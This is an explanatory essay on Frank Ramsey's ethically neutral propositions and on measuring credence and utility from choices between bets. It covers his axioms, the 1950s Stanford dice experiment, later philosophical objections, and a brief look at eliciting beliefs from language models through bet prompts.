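# Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition and the problem of reading probability from choices between bets

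## Why does accepting a bet not reveal how probable someone thinks an event is?

An ethically neutral proposition is one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how a person values any outcome. The term has nothing to do with morality. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, introduced it in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 that appeared in 1931, after his death. Ramsey wanted to work out how strongly people believe things from what they choose. Whether they take a bet doesn't show this on its own, because it depends both on how probable they think the event is and on how much they care about what they would win or lose. Philosophers and statisticians have since found other ways of separating the two, and researchers who study language models, the AI systems that produce text, now face the same problem.

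Suppose a colleague offers Anna a bet in which she wins $20 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it stays dry. Anna refuses, but her colleague can't tell from this how probable she thinks rain is. She might give rain a 30% chance and value every dollar equally, in which case she would lose a dollar on average (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1). Or she might give rain a 60% chance but need her last $10 for the bus home, so that losing it would matter twice as much to her as winning $20. She should then refuse as well, because 0.6 × 1 is less than 0.4 × 2.

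### The condition for taking a bet

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Most people have a credence of about 0.5 that a tossed coin will land heads. A *utility* is a number for how much a chooser values an outcome. If Anna likes tea better than water, tea has the higher utility for her. She *prefers* tea if she would pick it when offered both, and she is *indifferent* between two options if she prefers neither, as most people are between two ten-dollar bills. A chooser whose answers vary counts as indifferent if they pick each option equally often. An option's *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the chooser's credence that it will occur. If Anna has a credence of 0.25 that a raffle ticket will win a prize of utility 8, and losing has utility 0, the ticket's expected utility is 2.

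Now let p be the chooser's credence in the event, G the utility they would gain by winning, and L the utility they would lose by losing, both counted from where they stand if they refuse. A chooser who maximizes expected utility takes the bet when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

and is indifferent when the two sides are equal. The same condition, rearranged, is p > L / (G + L). The quantity on the right is the *decision threshold*, the credence above which the chooser takes the bet. If Anna counts every dollar alike, her threshold is 10 / (20 + 10), or one third.

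Even a chooser who is exactly indifferent to a bet leaves the credence open, because every credence between 0 and 1 has a ratio of loss to gain that fits:

| Credence in the event (p) | Ratio of loss to gain (L/G) that makes the chooser indifferent |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Inferring credences from bets can make the less confident of two people appear the more confident. Suppose Clara and Ben each have $100, and someone offers both of them a bet on the home team that wins or loses them $100. Clara has a credence of 0.7 that the home team will win, but she needs her $100 for tomorrow's rent. Her utilities for having $0, $100 and $200 are 0, 8 and 10. Winning would raise her utility by 2 and losing would lower it by 8, so she weighs 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 against 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and refuses. Ben has a credence of only 0.3, but he is stranded abroad and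 a ticket home costs $200. His utilities for the same sums are 0, 2 and 10, so he weighs 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 against 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and accepts. An onlooker who assumed that each of them values every dollar equally would put Ben's credence above 0.5 and Clara's below it.

Offering Clara more bets does not help by itself. Suppose the onlooker raises her possible winnings until she has no preference between accepting and declining, and this happens when she stands to win $300, which would leave her with $400. This gives the onlooker another equation but adds an unknown, the utility of $400. Even if the onlooker knew her utilities for $0 and $100, her indifference would fit a credence of 0.7 if $400 had a utility of about 11.4, and a credence of 0.5 if it had a utility of 16.

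Clara's onlooker lacks *identification*, the property that only one value of a hidden quantity fits the choices, given stated assumptions. In a simpler case, someone prefers apples to pears and pears to plums. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 7 and 0. The choices identify the order of the three fruits but not the size of the gaps between their utilities.

A *representation theorem* is a proof that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility for some credences and utilities. One typical axiom is transitivity: whoever prefers apples to pears and pears to plums must prefer apples to plums. Measuring someone's credences also requires a proof that only one set of credences fits their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sorts the classic results by their starting points. John von Neumann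 and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities in 1944 from preferences and known probabilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from preferences and known utilities. Ramsey, and later the American statistician Leonard Savage, derived both from preferences alone.

### Utility has no natural zero or unit

Other utilities would fit Clara's choice as well as 0, 8 and 10. If we multiply each by 5 and add 30, they become 30, 70 and 80. Refusing the bet then has an expected utility of 70 and accepting it has 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65, so she still refuses. In general, nobody can tell a utility function u from a × u + b by looking at choices, as long as a is positive. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004), which reconstructs Ramsey's proof, includes this limit in its statement of the theorem.

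The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* compares this to temperature. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50. But a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale (36 Fahrenheit degrees against 18). Similarly, it is meaningless to say that Clara values $200 one and a quarter times as much as $100, because the new numbers give a different ratio. But her loss is four times her gain on both scales (8 against 2, and 40 against 10).

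The decision threshold depends only on that ratio. If we knew L/G for a bet to which a chooser is indifferent, we could read the chooser's credence from the table above. But it is hard to find L/G without already knowing the credence.

### Ramsey's objections to bets for money

Ramsey rejected the idea that a strong belief comes with a strong feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He looked instead at how far a person is prepared to act on a belief. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, thinks that Ramsey dismissed the measurement of feelings too quickly, and that describing beliefs only by their effects leaves open what they are. This is a fair objection about psychology, but it does not affect the use of choices as evidence of belief.

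The traditional way to measure how strongly someone believes something was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds they would accept. This method assigns a credence of one third to someone who will bet at 2 to 1 but no lower. Ramsey called it "fundamentally sound", but also not general enough and bound to be inexact.

Bets measure credence inexactly partly because an extra dollar is worth less to a person the more money she has. Suppose Dora has $100, her utility is the square root of her total in dollars, and her credence that a coin will land heads is 0.5. A bet that wins her $44 on heads and loses her $36 on tails would move her utility from 10 to either 12 or 8, so she is indifferent between accepting and declining it. An observer who counts dollars would calculate her credence as 36 / (44 + 36) = 0.45. She would also be indifferent to a bet that wins her $300 or loses her whole $100,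 since her utility would become either 20 or 0, and the observer would then calculate 0.25. Dora shows *risk aversion*, which means she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. De Finetti's answer to this problem was to keep the stakes small.

Ramsey also objected that people may like or dislike the excitement of gambling, or bet for other reasons, such as balancing a bookmaker's accounts. Knowing the utility of every sum of money would not correct for this, because the pleasure comes from betting itself rather than from the winnings. Suppose someone would gain 5 units of utility by winning and lose 5 by losing, and the thrill of betting adds 1 either way. That person accepts the bet at any credence in winning above 0.4. If they dislike betting, so that it takes away 1 unit instead, the threshold rises to 0.6.

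Ramsey compared the difficulty to separating two forces acting together. When wind and current both push a boat, a sailor can learn only their combined effect from its track. To learn the strength of the current, the sailor needs a calm day or a way to make the wind push equally in both directions.

Ramsey also worried that offering someone a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure, just as a physicist who brings a charge into an electric field to measure it may disturb the field. A person who hears a stranger offer generous odds against rain may wonder what the stranger knows. The bet can also affect the event itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who bets a large sum on sleeping well and then lies awake. In other cases the event changes what the prize is worth. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would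 have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could not have spent the winnings, so the bet's value to him hardly depended on how probable he thought the end of the world was.

Some philosophers try to avoid these disturbances by asking which odds a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place. This removes the stake that the gambler would lose sleep over. But the evidence is then the person's judgment about a bet rather than an actual choice, and people can misjudge how they would choose.

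### What counts as a choice by a language model

A language model chooses by writing an answer to a prompt. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a prompt that describes a patient and offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has chronic kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The model has to write out its reasoning and then either "Accept the bet" or "Decline the bet". The points are never awarded, and the prompt asks whether the model "would recommend accepting this bet", so it is unclear who would gain or lose them. The program normally draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can get different answers. Some researchers switch this randomness off, as Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did in *Sparks of Rationality*. Researchers can also repeat a question in separate conversations, so that the model has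 no record of having answered it before, whereas a person may remember the question. *Artificial Effort* (2026), a study that offered models money in words only, used 20 independent runs for each task. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers. When Tak and colleagues offered a model either $20 or $30, it wrote that it could not actually receive money, leaned several times towards answering "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

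Smolin and Wilder's example raises the same problem as Anna's refusal. A model gives an event a probability of 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. If every point is worth the same, the model should accept the bet at any probability above one third, so its two answers conflict. But they are consistent if losing one point matters more than one and a half times as much as gaining two. Smolin and Wilder grant in a footnote that risk aversion could explain why a model behaves differently when the decision takes the form of a bet.

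Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, faced the reverse problem. They wanted to infer how heavily models weigh a missed disease against a false alarm, but the same diagnosis can fit different weights depending on the model's credence. So they asked for the probability in a separate prompt and treated the reply as the model's credence. This let them estimate the ratio of the two weights, though not their absolute size, for the reason that applied to Clara. The method depends on the assumption that the model uses the reported probability when it makes the diagnosis.

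*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that instead fix the utilities by telling the model which ones to use, so that only its credence is unknown. This works to the extent that the model actually uses them.

Choices are also ambiguous in a way that more data of the same kind cannot resolve. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey may think that clouds make rain likely, or may just like carrying an umbrella under a grey sky. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) concedes that no observation can distinguish a chooser with beliefs about the world from one whose preferences happen to vary with the evidence. The paper rules out the second possibility by assuming that utility depends on the action and the state of the world, but not on the evidence.

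Every method of reading credences from choices has to assume something about what the chooser values. Ramsey assumed that there is a proposition whose truth or falsity does not matter to the chooser, so that swapping the prizes attached to each would isolate the credence. Savage stated his assumptions as axioms about choices between acts, and de Finetti relied on small stakes. What exactly does each of them assume, and can anyone check those assumptions when the chooser is a language model?

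## How did Ramsey measure belief with a proposition the chooser does not care about?

Ramsey measured utilities first and credences afterwards, the reverse of Savage's later order. Ramsey started from one event that the chooser thinks exactly as likely as not, used bets on that event to build a scale of utility, and then used the scale to find the chooser's credence in anything else. It is hard to find the first event without already knowing any utilities, and Ramsey needed an ethically neutral proposition to do it.

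Ramsey assumed that the chooser maximizes expected utility, at least roughly. As Suppes recounts, Ramsey described the psychology behind this assumption as "now universally discarded", but he thought it close to the truth in the cases that concerned him, and useful in the way that Newtonian mechanics is useful despite being false. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reads him as needing the theory to hold only for preferences that people form deliberately, when they are sober and not in distress. Ramsey's method therefore shows how to find people's credences if they maximize expected utility, but it can't show that they do.

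### What makes a proposition ethically neutral

Ramsey defined a proposition P as neutral for someone who equally values any two possible worlds that differ only in whether P is true. A possible world here is a complete way that things might be. The definition relied on Ludwig Wittgenstein's early theory that all propositions are built from atomic ones, each of which can be true or false independently of the rest. This independence allows two worlds to differ in only one proposition. Ramsey counted a compound proposition as neutral if all its atomic propositions were neutral.

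Few philosophers still accept Wittgenstein's theory, so modern versions do without it. In Bradley's version, P is ethically neutral if, for every outcome A, the chooser is indifferent between

A, A with P, and A with not-P.

Bradley's example is a dust storm on Mars. For nearly everyone, a week's holiday is as good with a Martian dust storm as without one.

Bradley points out that every proposition affects the value of bets on itself. A dust storm, for example, would matter to someone holding a ticket that pays $100 if there is one. No proposition could be neutral if the definition covered bets as well as ordinary outcomes, so Bradley leaves bets out of the definition. Philosophers dispute whether any proposition is neutral even in this narrower sense.

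The outcomes must also leave open whether P is true. If P is "it rains all day", a picnic in unbroken sunshine cannot be the prize for P being true. Ramsey first described his outcomes as whole possible worlds, but a whole world already settles whether it rains. He corrected this in a footnote, writing that the two prizes must be "so far undefined as to be compatible with both" P and its negation. Elliott explains that the correction was necessary because in the next step each prize is offered once if P is true and once if P is false, and one of those bets would be impossible if the prize itself ruled P in or out.

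### The prize swap

Suppose a chooser prefers prize A to prize B. The *prize swap* is a comparison of two bets:

- A if P is true, B if P is false
- B if P is true, A if P is false

If P is ethically neutral and the chooser is indifferent between these bets, the chooser's credence in P is one half. To see why, let p be the credence and u the utility. Indifference means that

p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B) = p × u(B) + (1 − p) × u(A)

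which we can rearrange as

(2p − 1) × (u(A) − u(B)) = 0.

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. The chooser prefers A to B, so u(A) − u(B) is not zero. Therefore 2p − 1 must be zero, and p is one half.

Suppose Dora's utility is the square root of the total dollars she ends up with, and every sum from here on is such a total. Let P be the proposition that Mars had an even number of dust storms last year. She doesn't know whether P is true, and she doesn't care. If her credence in P were 0.6, the bet "$100 if even, $0 if odd" would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the swapped bet would have 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she would prefer the first. If her credence were 0.4, she would prefer the swapped bet. The two bets have the same expected utility, 5, only if her credence is 0.5.

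An observer only needs to know that she would rather have $100 than nothing, not that $100 has a utility of 10 for her. The preference has to be strict, because someone who doesn't mind which of two identical ten-dollar bills they get will be indifferent to the swap whatever they think about Mars.

The prize swap also cancels the effect of any liking or dislike of gambling, because both options are bets. If the thrill adds 1 unit of utility to each bet, Dora compares 6 with 6 instead of 5 with 5 and remains indifferent.

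### What goes wrong when the chooser does care

Suppose P is now "the home team wins", and the chooser is a fan. A win might make the fan happier by 3 units, whatever prize comes with it. This doesn't affect the choice between the two bets, because it adds 3p to the expected utility of each.

The method gives the wrong credence when the result changes how much the fan values the prizes. Let A be a party with other fans, worth 12 after a win and 8 after a defeat, and let B be an evening at home, worth 0 either way. If p is the fan's credence in a win, a bet that gives A after a win and B after a defeat has an expected utility of 12p, and the reverse bet has 8(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.4. A fan with that credence will be indifferent between the bets, and an observer who treats the result as neutral will wrongly assign a credence of 0.5. If the fan's credence is 0.5, the bets are worth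 6 and 4, so the fan will prefer the first and the observer will overestimate their confidence in a win.

In Elliott's example, the prizes are a puppy and a kitten, and the proposition is that puppies spread disease while kittens do not. A puppy is a worse prize if the proposition is true.

For the swap to work, the gap in utility between A and B has to be the same whether P is true or false. If the gap is D when P is true and E when P is false, the chooser is indifferent when the probability of P is E / (D + E), which is one half only when D and E are equal. Ethical neutrality guarantees that they are equal, but it is slightly stronger than the swap requires, since it also excludes a fan who is happier after a win but whose gap between A and B stays the same.

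### Measuring utility with a fifty-fifty event

Once Ramsey has a neutral proposition with a credence of one half, he can compare differences in utility. Take four outcomes, A, B, C and D, and suppose the chooser is indifferent between "A if P, D if not" and "B if P, C if not". Both branches have the same weight, so we can drop the credences and write

u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), or u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

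The step from B up to A is then worth as much as the step from D up to C. For instance, Dora is indifferent between a bet on P that leaves her with $81 or $9 and one that leaves her with $49 or $25, because (9 + 3) / 2 and (7 + 5) / 2 are both 6. Her observer learns from this that going from $49 to $81 is worth as much to her as going from $9 to $25, although the first step is twice as many dollars.

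The same event can be used to find midpoints. The observer gives $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, which is allowed because the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The observer then looks for the sure sum that Dora finds exactly as good as "$100 if P, $0 if not". This turns out to be $25, so $25 has a utility of 0.5. If she valued every dollar equally, it would have been $50. The observer can then divide the intervals on either side of $25 in the same way:

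| Bet on the neutral event | Sure sum that Dora finds equally good | Utility of that sum |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or $0 | $25 | 0.5 |
| $100 or $25 | $56.25 | 0.75 |
| $25 or $0 | $6.25 | 0.25 |

Repeating this makes the scale as fine as the observer likes. To extend it upwards, the observer finds a sum for which $100 is the midpoint between it and $0. For Dora this sum is $400, so its utility is 2. The observer never has to know that her utility is a square root, because the numbers come entirely from her choices.

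These midpoints come from comparing a bet with a sure sum, so the thrill of gambling no longer cancels. In square-root units, the bet on $100 or $0 is worth 5 to Dora. If gambling itself added 1 unit, the bet would be worth 6, and she would value it the same as $36 rather than $25. Comparing two bets, such as $81 or $9 against $49 or $25, avoids this problem because both options involve gambling.

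### From utilities to any other credence

The observer can now find out how probable Dora thinks rain is. She is offered $100 if it rains and $0 if it does not, and the observer looks for a sure sum that she finds equally good. Suppose it is $56.25. Her credence p must then satisfy

0.75 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0

so p is 0.75. An observer who counted dollars would have divided 56.25 by 100 and got 0.56.

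In general, if the chooser is indifferent between having C for sure and having A if P is true and B if it is false, then

p = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)).

This is a ratio of differences in utility, so it doesn't depend on which zero and unit the observer picked. Ramsey also had to assume that it doesn't depend on the prizes. Suppose the observer offers Dora $100 if it rains and $36 if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.75 in rain, she should find this as good as $81. In square-root units the ratio is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6), which is 0.75 again. The observer who counts dollars would now get 45/64, or about 0.70, and so would infer two different credences from one belief.

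Rain does not have to be ethically neutral, but Ramsey noted that prize A must then include the truth of P and prize B its falsity. The prizes in Dora's bet are therefore "$100 and rain" and "$0 and no rain". Suppose rain spoils her plans for the money, so that $100 with rain has a utility of only 0.8, while $0 without rain still has a utility of 0. If her credence in rain is 0.75, she would find the bet as good as a sure outcome of utility 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 correctly gives 0.75, whereas dividing it by 1, the utility of $100 in general, would wrongly give 0.6.

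Ramsey then used more complicated bets to define the credence someone has in one proposition given another, and he argued that credences measured in this way obey the laws of probability. He concluded that anyone whose credences broke those laws would also break the laws of preference. To show that credences add up properly, Ramsey assumed that for every level of value there is a world at that level in which P is true and another in which P is false. Bradley found that this assumption contradicts other parts of Ramsey's framework. To repair the argument, Bradley assumes instead that for any propositions P and Q there is some R such that P and R together are exactly as good as Q. On this assumption, however unpleasant rain is, something could accompany it and make up for it.

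### Offering someone the weather

Bets with "$100 and rain" as a prize are strange to offer, because nobody can arrange the weather. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had "the power of the Almighty" and could convince the chooser of that power. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that doing so would drastically change the beliefs the experimenter wants to measure. Ramsey had made much the same complaint about ordinary bets.

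Bradley answers that the chooser doesn't have to believe in the experimenter's powers. The experimenter can ask which option the person would prefer if both were really available. The evidence is then people's reports of their preferences rather than their observed choices. Bradley accepts this drawback, and distinguishes asking about preferences from asking people how strongly they believe something, which Ramsey thought they could not reliably tell by looking inward. But relying on reports makes the method unusable on a chooser without language. An experimenter who relies only on observed choices could, as Bradley puts it, apply the method to earthworms as well as philosophers.

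### The eight axioms

Ramsey listed eight axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the scale of utility to exist. In plain words, and using "gap" for a difference in utility, they are:

1. There is at least one ethically neutral proposition in which the chooser has a credence of one half.
2. Any such proposition will do. Someone who is indifferent between two bets on one of them is indifferent between the same two bets on another. Also, if the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D, the chooser prefers A to B exactly when they prefer C to D.
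3. Someone who is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, is indifferent between X and Z.
4. If one gap equals a second, and the second equals a third, then the first equals the third.
5. For any outcomes A, B and C, there is an outcome D such that the gap between A and D equals the gap between B and C.
6. For any two outcomes, there is one halfway between them in utility.
7. An axiom of continuity, for which Ramsey wrote only that "any progression has a limit".
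8. An Archimedean axiom, which he named but did not write out. Axioms of this kind normally rule out an outcome that is infinitely better or worse than another.

Ramsey did not prove that these axioms are enough. He said that filling in the details would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Elliott notes that Ramsey also left out an axiom he needed. In defining a credence of one half, Ramsey says an axiom will guarantee that someone who is indifferent to the swap for one pair of prizes is indifferent for all pairs, but that axiom is not among his eight and does not follow from them. Without it, a person could be indifferent when the prizes are $100 and $0 but not when they are a puppy and a kitten, and the method would not yield a single answer.

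The seventh axiom is the most obscure. Elliott guesses that Ramsey wanted every bet to have a sure outcome that is exactly as good, which he needs to calculate credences. Bradley, who replaces Ramsey's worlds with propositions, leaves the axiom out as redundant.

Despite these gaps, Suppes judges the axioms "essentially correct", and Bradley shows how a proof can go, using the mathematician Otto Hölder's work on when a quantity can be measured. Suppose someone without a ruler can always judge whether one pair of posts along a road is at least as far apart as another. Suppose also that these judgments are transitive, reverse when the pairs are reversed, and remain consistent when adjacent distances are joined. If there are enough posts to copy any distance elsewhere on the road, and no distance is infinitely larger than another, then we can give every post a number so that the differences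 between the numbers match the judgments. We are free to choose only the zero and the unit.

In Ramsey's theory, outcomes take the place of the posts, and he uses bets on the neutral event to compare the distances between them. His axioms make these comparisons behave as Hölder's theory requires. Bradley thinks Ramsey would have known Hölder's work, but Suppes thinks this unlikely, since Ramsey cited a much simpler account of measurement by the physicist Norman Campbell.

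The first, fifth and sixth axioms are *structural axioms*. They require enough options or events to exist for measurement, and maximizing expected utility does not by itself imply them. Someone who could only ever receive $0 or $100 might maximize expected utility and still violate the sixth axiom, because no option would have a utility halfway between the two. The sixth axiom requires infinitely many levels of utility, because every midpoint creates two new intervals that need midpoints of their own. Dora's observer would soon need amounts that can't be paid in whole cents, since the midpoint between $0 and $6.25 is $1.5625.

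Some of the other axioms also don't look like rules that a reasonable person must follow. Bradley thinks hardly anyone would accept the fourth as a requirement of rationality unless they already believed in expected utility. He instead defends the axioms as conditions under which measurement is possible, much as a surveyor's methods depend on light travelling in straight lines.

### Dice marked with nonsense syllables

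In 1954 the Stanford philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried out Ramsey's method on nineteen male students, whom they hired through the university's employment service. They reported the results in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes 1955) and then in a 1957 book, *Decision Making*.

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had already measured utility at Harvard in 1948 and 1949, by offering people bets that they could take or refuse, at probabilities the experimenter announced. Davidson and colleagues objected that this experiment assumed people's credences matched the announced probabilities, and that a taste for gambling would affect the appeal of betting but not of refusing. They also objected that Mosteller and Nogee had not checked systematically that equal gaps between their numbers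 stood for equal gaps in utility.

The Stanford group first needed an event with a credence of one half. A coin did not work because, according to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, people in the pilot studies often preferred winning on heads to winning the same amount on tails. Moscati takes this to show that they thought heads more probable. They may also have found it more satisfying to win on heads, and swapping the prizes does not separate these two explanations. The experimenters turned to dice with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the others, since hardly anyone has opinions or feelings about either. They used three such dice with different pairs of syllables and changed dice after every throw, because most students thought a syllable less likely to come up again after it had come up several times in a row.

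Each student received $2 in chips and played for real money. To test the swap, the experimenters made one of the two bets a cent or so better than the other and checked that the student always took the better one. In one offer, the student could bet on XEQ to win 7¢ or on WUH to win 8¢, with a 6¢ loss if the bet failed, and had to choose WUH to pass. In a later offer the prize for XEQ was 9¢, and the student had to choose XEQ. For someone who values each cent equally, these two choices imply a credence in WUH between about 0.48 and 0.52. All nineteen students passed.

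Nobody announces exact indifference, so the experimenters had to infer it from choices. Mosteller and Nogee had called people indifferent if they accepted a bet half the time, but the Stanford students gave the same answer whenever they saw the same offer. Davidson and colleagues therefore looked for the point at which one extra cent changed a student's choice, and concluded that the point of indifference lay somewhere within that cent.

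They then built a scale of utility for each student. They assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4¢ and 1 to winning 6¢, and searched for the sums with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. The sum with a utility of −3, for example, is the loss that makes "win 6¢ or lose this much" as bad as losing 4¢ for certain, because (1 − 3) / 2 = −1. This was the only step that compared a bet with a sure sum. A third of the students needed a correction at this step, which the experimenters attributed to the students' feelings about gambling.

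Almost any pattern of answers would produce four such sums, so the test was whether the numbers predicted further choices. For instance, a student should be indifferent between a bet with utilities of 1 and −5 and one with utilities of −1 and −3, as both add up to −4. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed these checks. Of the four who failed, two did not want to gamble with their pay, and two were very tense, asked for advice and remarked on their own lack of system.

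The students' utility scales differed widely. Someone who valued every cent equally would have given a utility of 5 to a win of 26¢. One student gave it to a win of between 43¢ and 50¢, and another to a win of between 11¢ and 15¢. So even with stakes of a few cents, money would have been an inaccurate measure of what some of these students had to gain.

Eight students came back after a few days or weeks to have their utilities measured again, two of them twice. Three repeated their earlier choices exactly in the second session. The old and new ranges for a sum overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons. Four of the six failures came from one student, who had some difficulty with English.

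Finally, Davidson and colleagues used the scales to measure a credence other than one half. They had a die made that could land on only four of its sides, told seven of the students that it was fair, and offered them bets on one side against the other three. A student with a credence of 0.25 in that side would be indifferent between a bet with utilities of 3 if it came up and −1 if it did not, and a bet with utilities of −3 and 1, since the expected utility of both is 0. The experimenters measured each student's credence with three different sets of prizes. For five of the seven, at least one credence fitted all three measurements:

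| Student | Range of credences that fits all three sets of prizes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.21 to 0.24 |

Four of these ranges lie entirely below 0.25, although the students had heard that the die was fair. If they chose as Ramsey assumed, an experimenter who used the stated chance would have been slightly wrong about most of them. No single credence fits the choices of either of the other two students. One gave ranges of 0.41 to 1, 0.28 to 0.67 and 0.16 to 0.35, which have no value in common.

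The experiment did not test whether credences obey the laws of probability. The experimenters measured a student's credence in only one side of the die, so they could not check whether the credences in all four sides added up to 1. They had left this requirement out of their axioms because earlier evidence suggested that people were less likely to satisfy it than the others. They also did not need the infinitely many outcomes that Ramsey required. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) gives a version of the theory for a finite set of outcomes, and the Stanford experiment needed only six sums of money that were equally spaced in utility.

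R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a leading textbook on decision theory in 1957, called the experiment the most elegant in its area but doubted that its measurements would apply outside the laboratory. Suppes conceded in 1961 that such studies were still too fragile to support the large claims some people made for utility theory. He and Davidson had already had trouble with prizes other than money. Early in 1955 they offered seven music students bets with classical records as prizes. Many of the students' choices were intransitive, probably because the records seemed too much alike, and this made it hard even to rank the records by preference.

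## Are there any ethically neutral propositions, and can the method do without them?

The Stanford students had no feelings about the syllables ZOJ and ZEJ, which was enough for an experiment with stakes of a few cents. Ramsey's definition is stricter, because it requires a neutral proposition to make no difference to the value of any outcome. Several philosophers doubt that such propositions exist. If none exist, Ramsey's first axiom fails, and so do most of the others, because they compare differences in utility, which he defined using bets on a neutral proposition.

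### Worlds that differ in only one fact

Ramsey tested whether a proposition is ethically neutral by comparing two worlds that differ only in whether that proposition is true. But it's hard to change one fact and nothing else. If Mars had a dust storm last Tuesday, then dust moved and less sunlight reached the ground, so a world without the storm must differ in those ways too. Ramsey needed Wittgenstein's atomic propositions to avoid this problem, and without them the comparison has no clear meaning.

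Elliott also notes that, oddly, the definition makes a proposition's neutrality depend on how it is worded. Suppose "Mars had a dust storm" is neutral for Dora, but "it rains on Dora's wedding day" is not. Adding "and either it rains on Dora's wedding day or it does not" to the first proposition doesn't change which worlds it is true in. But the longer version has a part that isn't neutral, so by Ramsey's rule for compound propositions it isn't neutral either.

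### Betting on a politician's hair

In 1998 the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that almost nothing is neutral for anyone, even if atomic propositions exist. His example was the proposition that Dan Quayle, a former US vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel did not care whether this was true. But in some possible worlds he had bet money on it, and whether it was true would affect how good those worlds were for him. Because people can bet on anything, the same argument applies to every other proposition.

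Elliott replies that Ramsey's definition doesn't compare the worlds Sobel had in mind. Suppose Dora has bet on an even number, the number is even, and she has collected $100. Sobel compares this with a world in which the number is odd and she loses. Ramsey would compare it with a world in which the number is odd but everything else is the same, so she still has the $100, perhaps because the bookmaker miscounted. If Dora cares only about the money, she will value these two worlds equally.

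The reply works as a defence of Ramsey, but it depends on his atomic propositions because it assumes the payout can stay fixed while the number of hairs changes. Anyone who gives up atomic propositions needs another way to keep payouts out of the comparison.

### A bet in disguise

Bradley's definition of ethical neutrality leaves out bets and other conditional prospects, such as "a holiday if it rains". It requires only that P make no difference to the value of other propositions.

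Elliott shows that this restriction doesn't exclude enough. Let P be "the coin lands heads", and let Q be this statement:

Either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it lands tails and I get kicked in the shins.

Q is a proposition rather than a conditional prospect, and it leaves open how the coin lands. If Q is true, you get $100,000 if the coin lands heads and a kick if it lands tails. Hardly anyone would value these outcomes equally, so "the coin lands heads" is not neutral by Bradley's definition. We can construct a similar Q for any proposition that might be true or false. Elliott concludes that no such proposition even comes close to being neutral in this sense.

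Bradley admits that there may be no truly neutral propositions, but he thinks that some come close and that an idealized theory can reasonably assume that truly neutral ones exist. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a Martian dust storm is nearly neutral with respect to holidays, meals and sums of money, and nobody would offer Elliott's Q as a prize. Elliott therefore considers a narrower definition, which avoids the counterexample by requiring only that P make no difference to the outcomes that serve as prizes.

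Elliott still objects that Ramsey gave no reason to think any proposition is neutral, even in this narrower sense. Ramsey left it vague which outcomes count. His first axiom is structural, so a rational person need not satisfy it. Ramsey also wanted his method of measurement to explain what a credence is, and it would be strange to say that people for whom nothing is neutral have no credences.

### Prizes that leave P open and prizes that settle it

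The prizes in the swap leave open whether P is true, but the prizes that Ramsey later uses to measure a credence in rain specify whether it rains. If the prizes in the swap also specified whether P is true, P would not need to be neutral, because "$100 and rain" has a single utility whatever the chooser thinks of rain. But some of the bets would then be impossible, since nobody can receive "$100 and rain" if it stays dry.

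Elliott shows that allowing impossible bets would not help, because they would need utilities. Suppose P is a neutral proposition in which Dora has a credence of one half. Outcomes A and B include P, and outcome C includes its falsity. Let A have a utility of 10, and B and C a utility of 4. The gap between A and B is then equal to the gap between A and C. By Ramsey's test for equal gaps, Dora should be indifferent between these bets:

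- A if P is true, C if P is false
- B if P is true, A if P is false

The first bet is worth (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. The second gives Dora a utility of 4 if P is true and an impossible outcome if P is false, so it is worth 7 only if the impossible outcome has a utility of 10. If A had a utility of 16, the impossible outcome would need a utility of 16. No single number works in both cases, so Dora would have to prefer some impossibilities to others, for example being a married bachelor to being a square circle.

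The alternative is to require that every outcome leave open some neutral proposition with a credence of one half. This is a much stronger assumption than Ramsey's first axiom, which requires only that one such proposition exist.

### Replacing the swap

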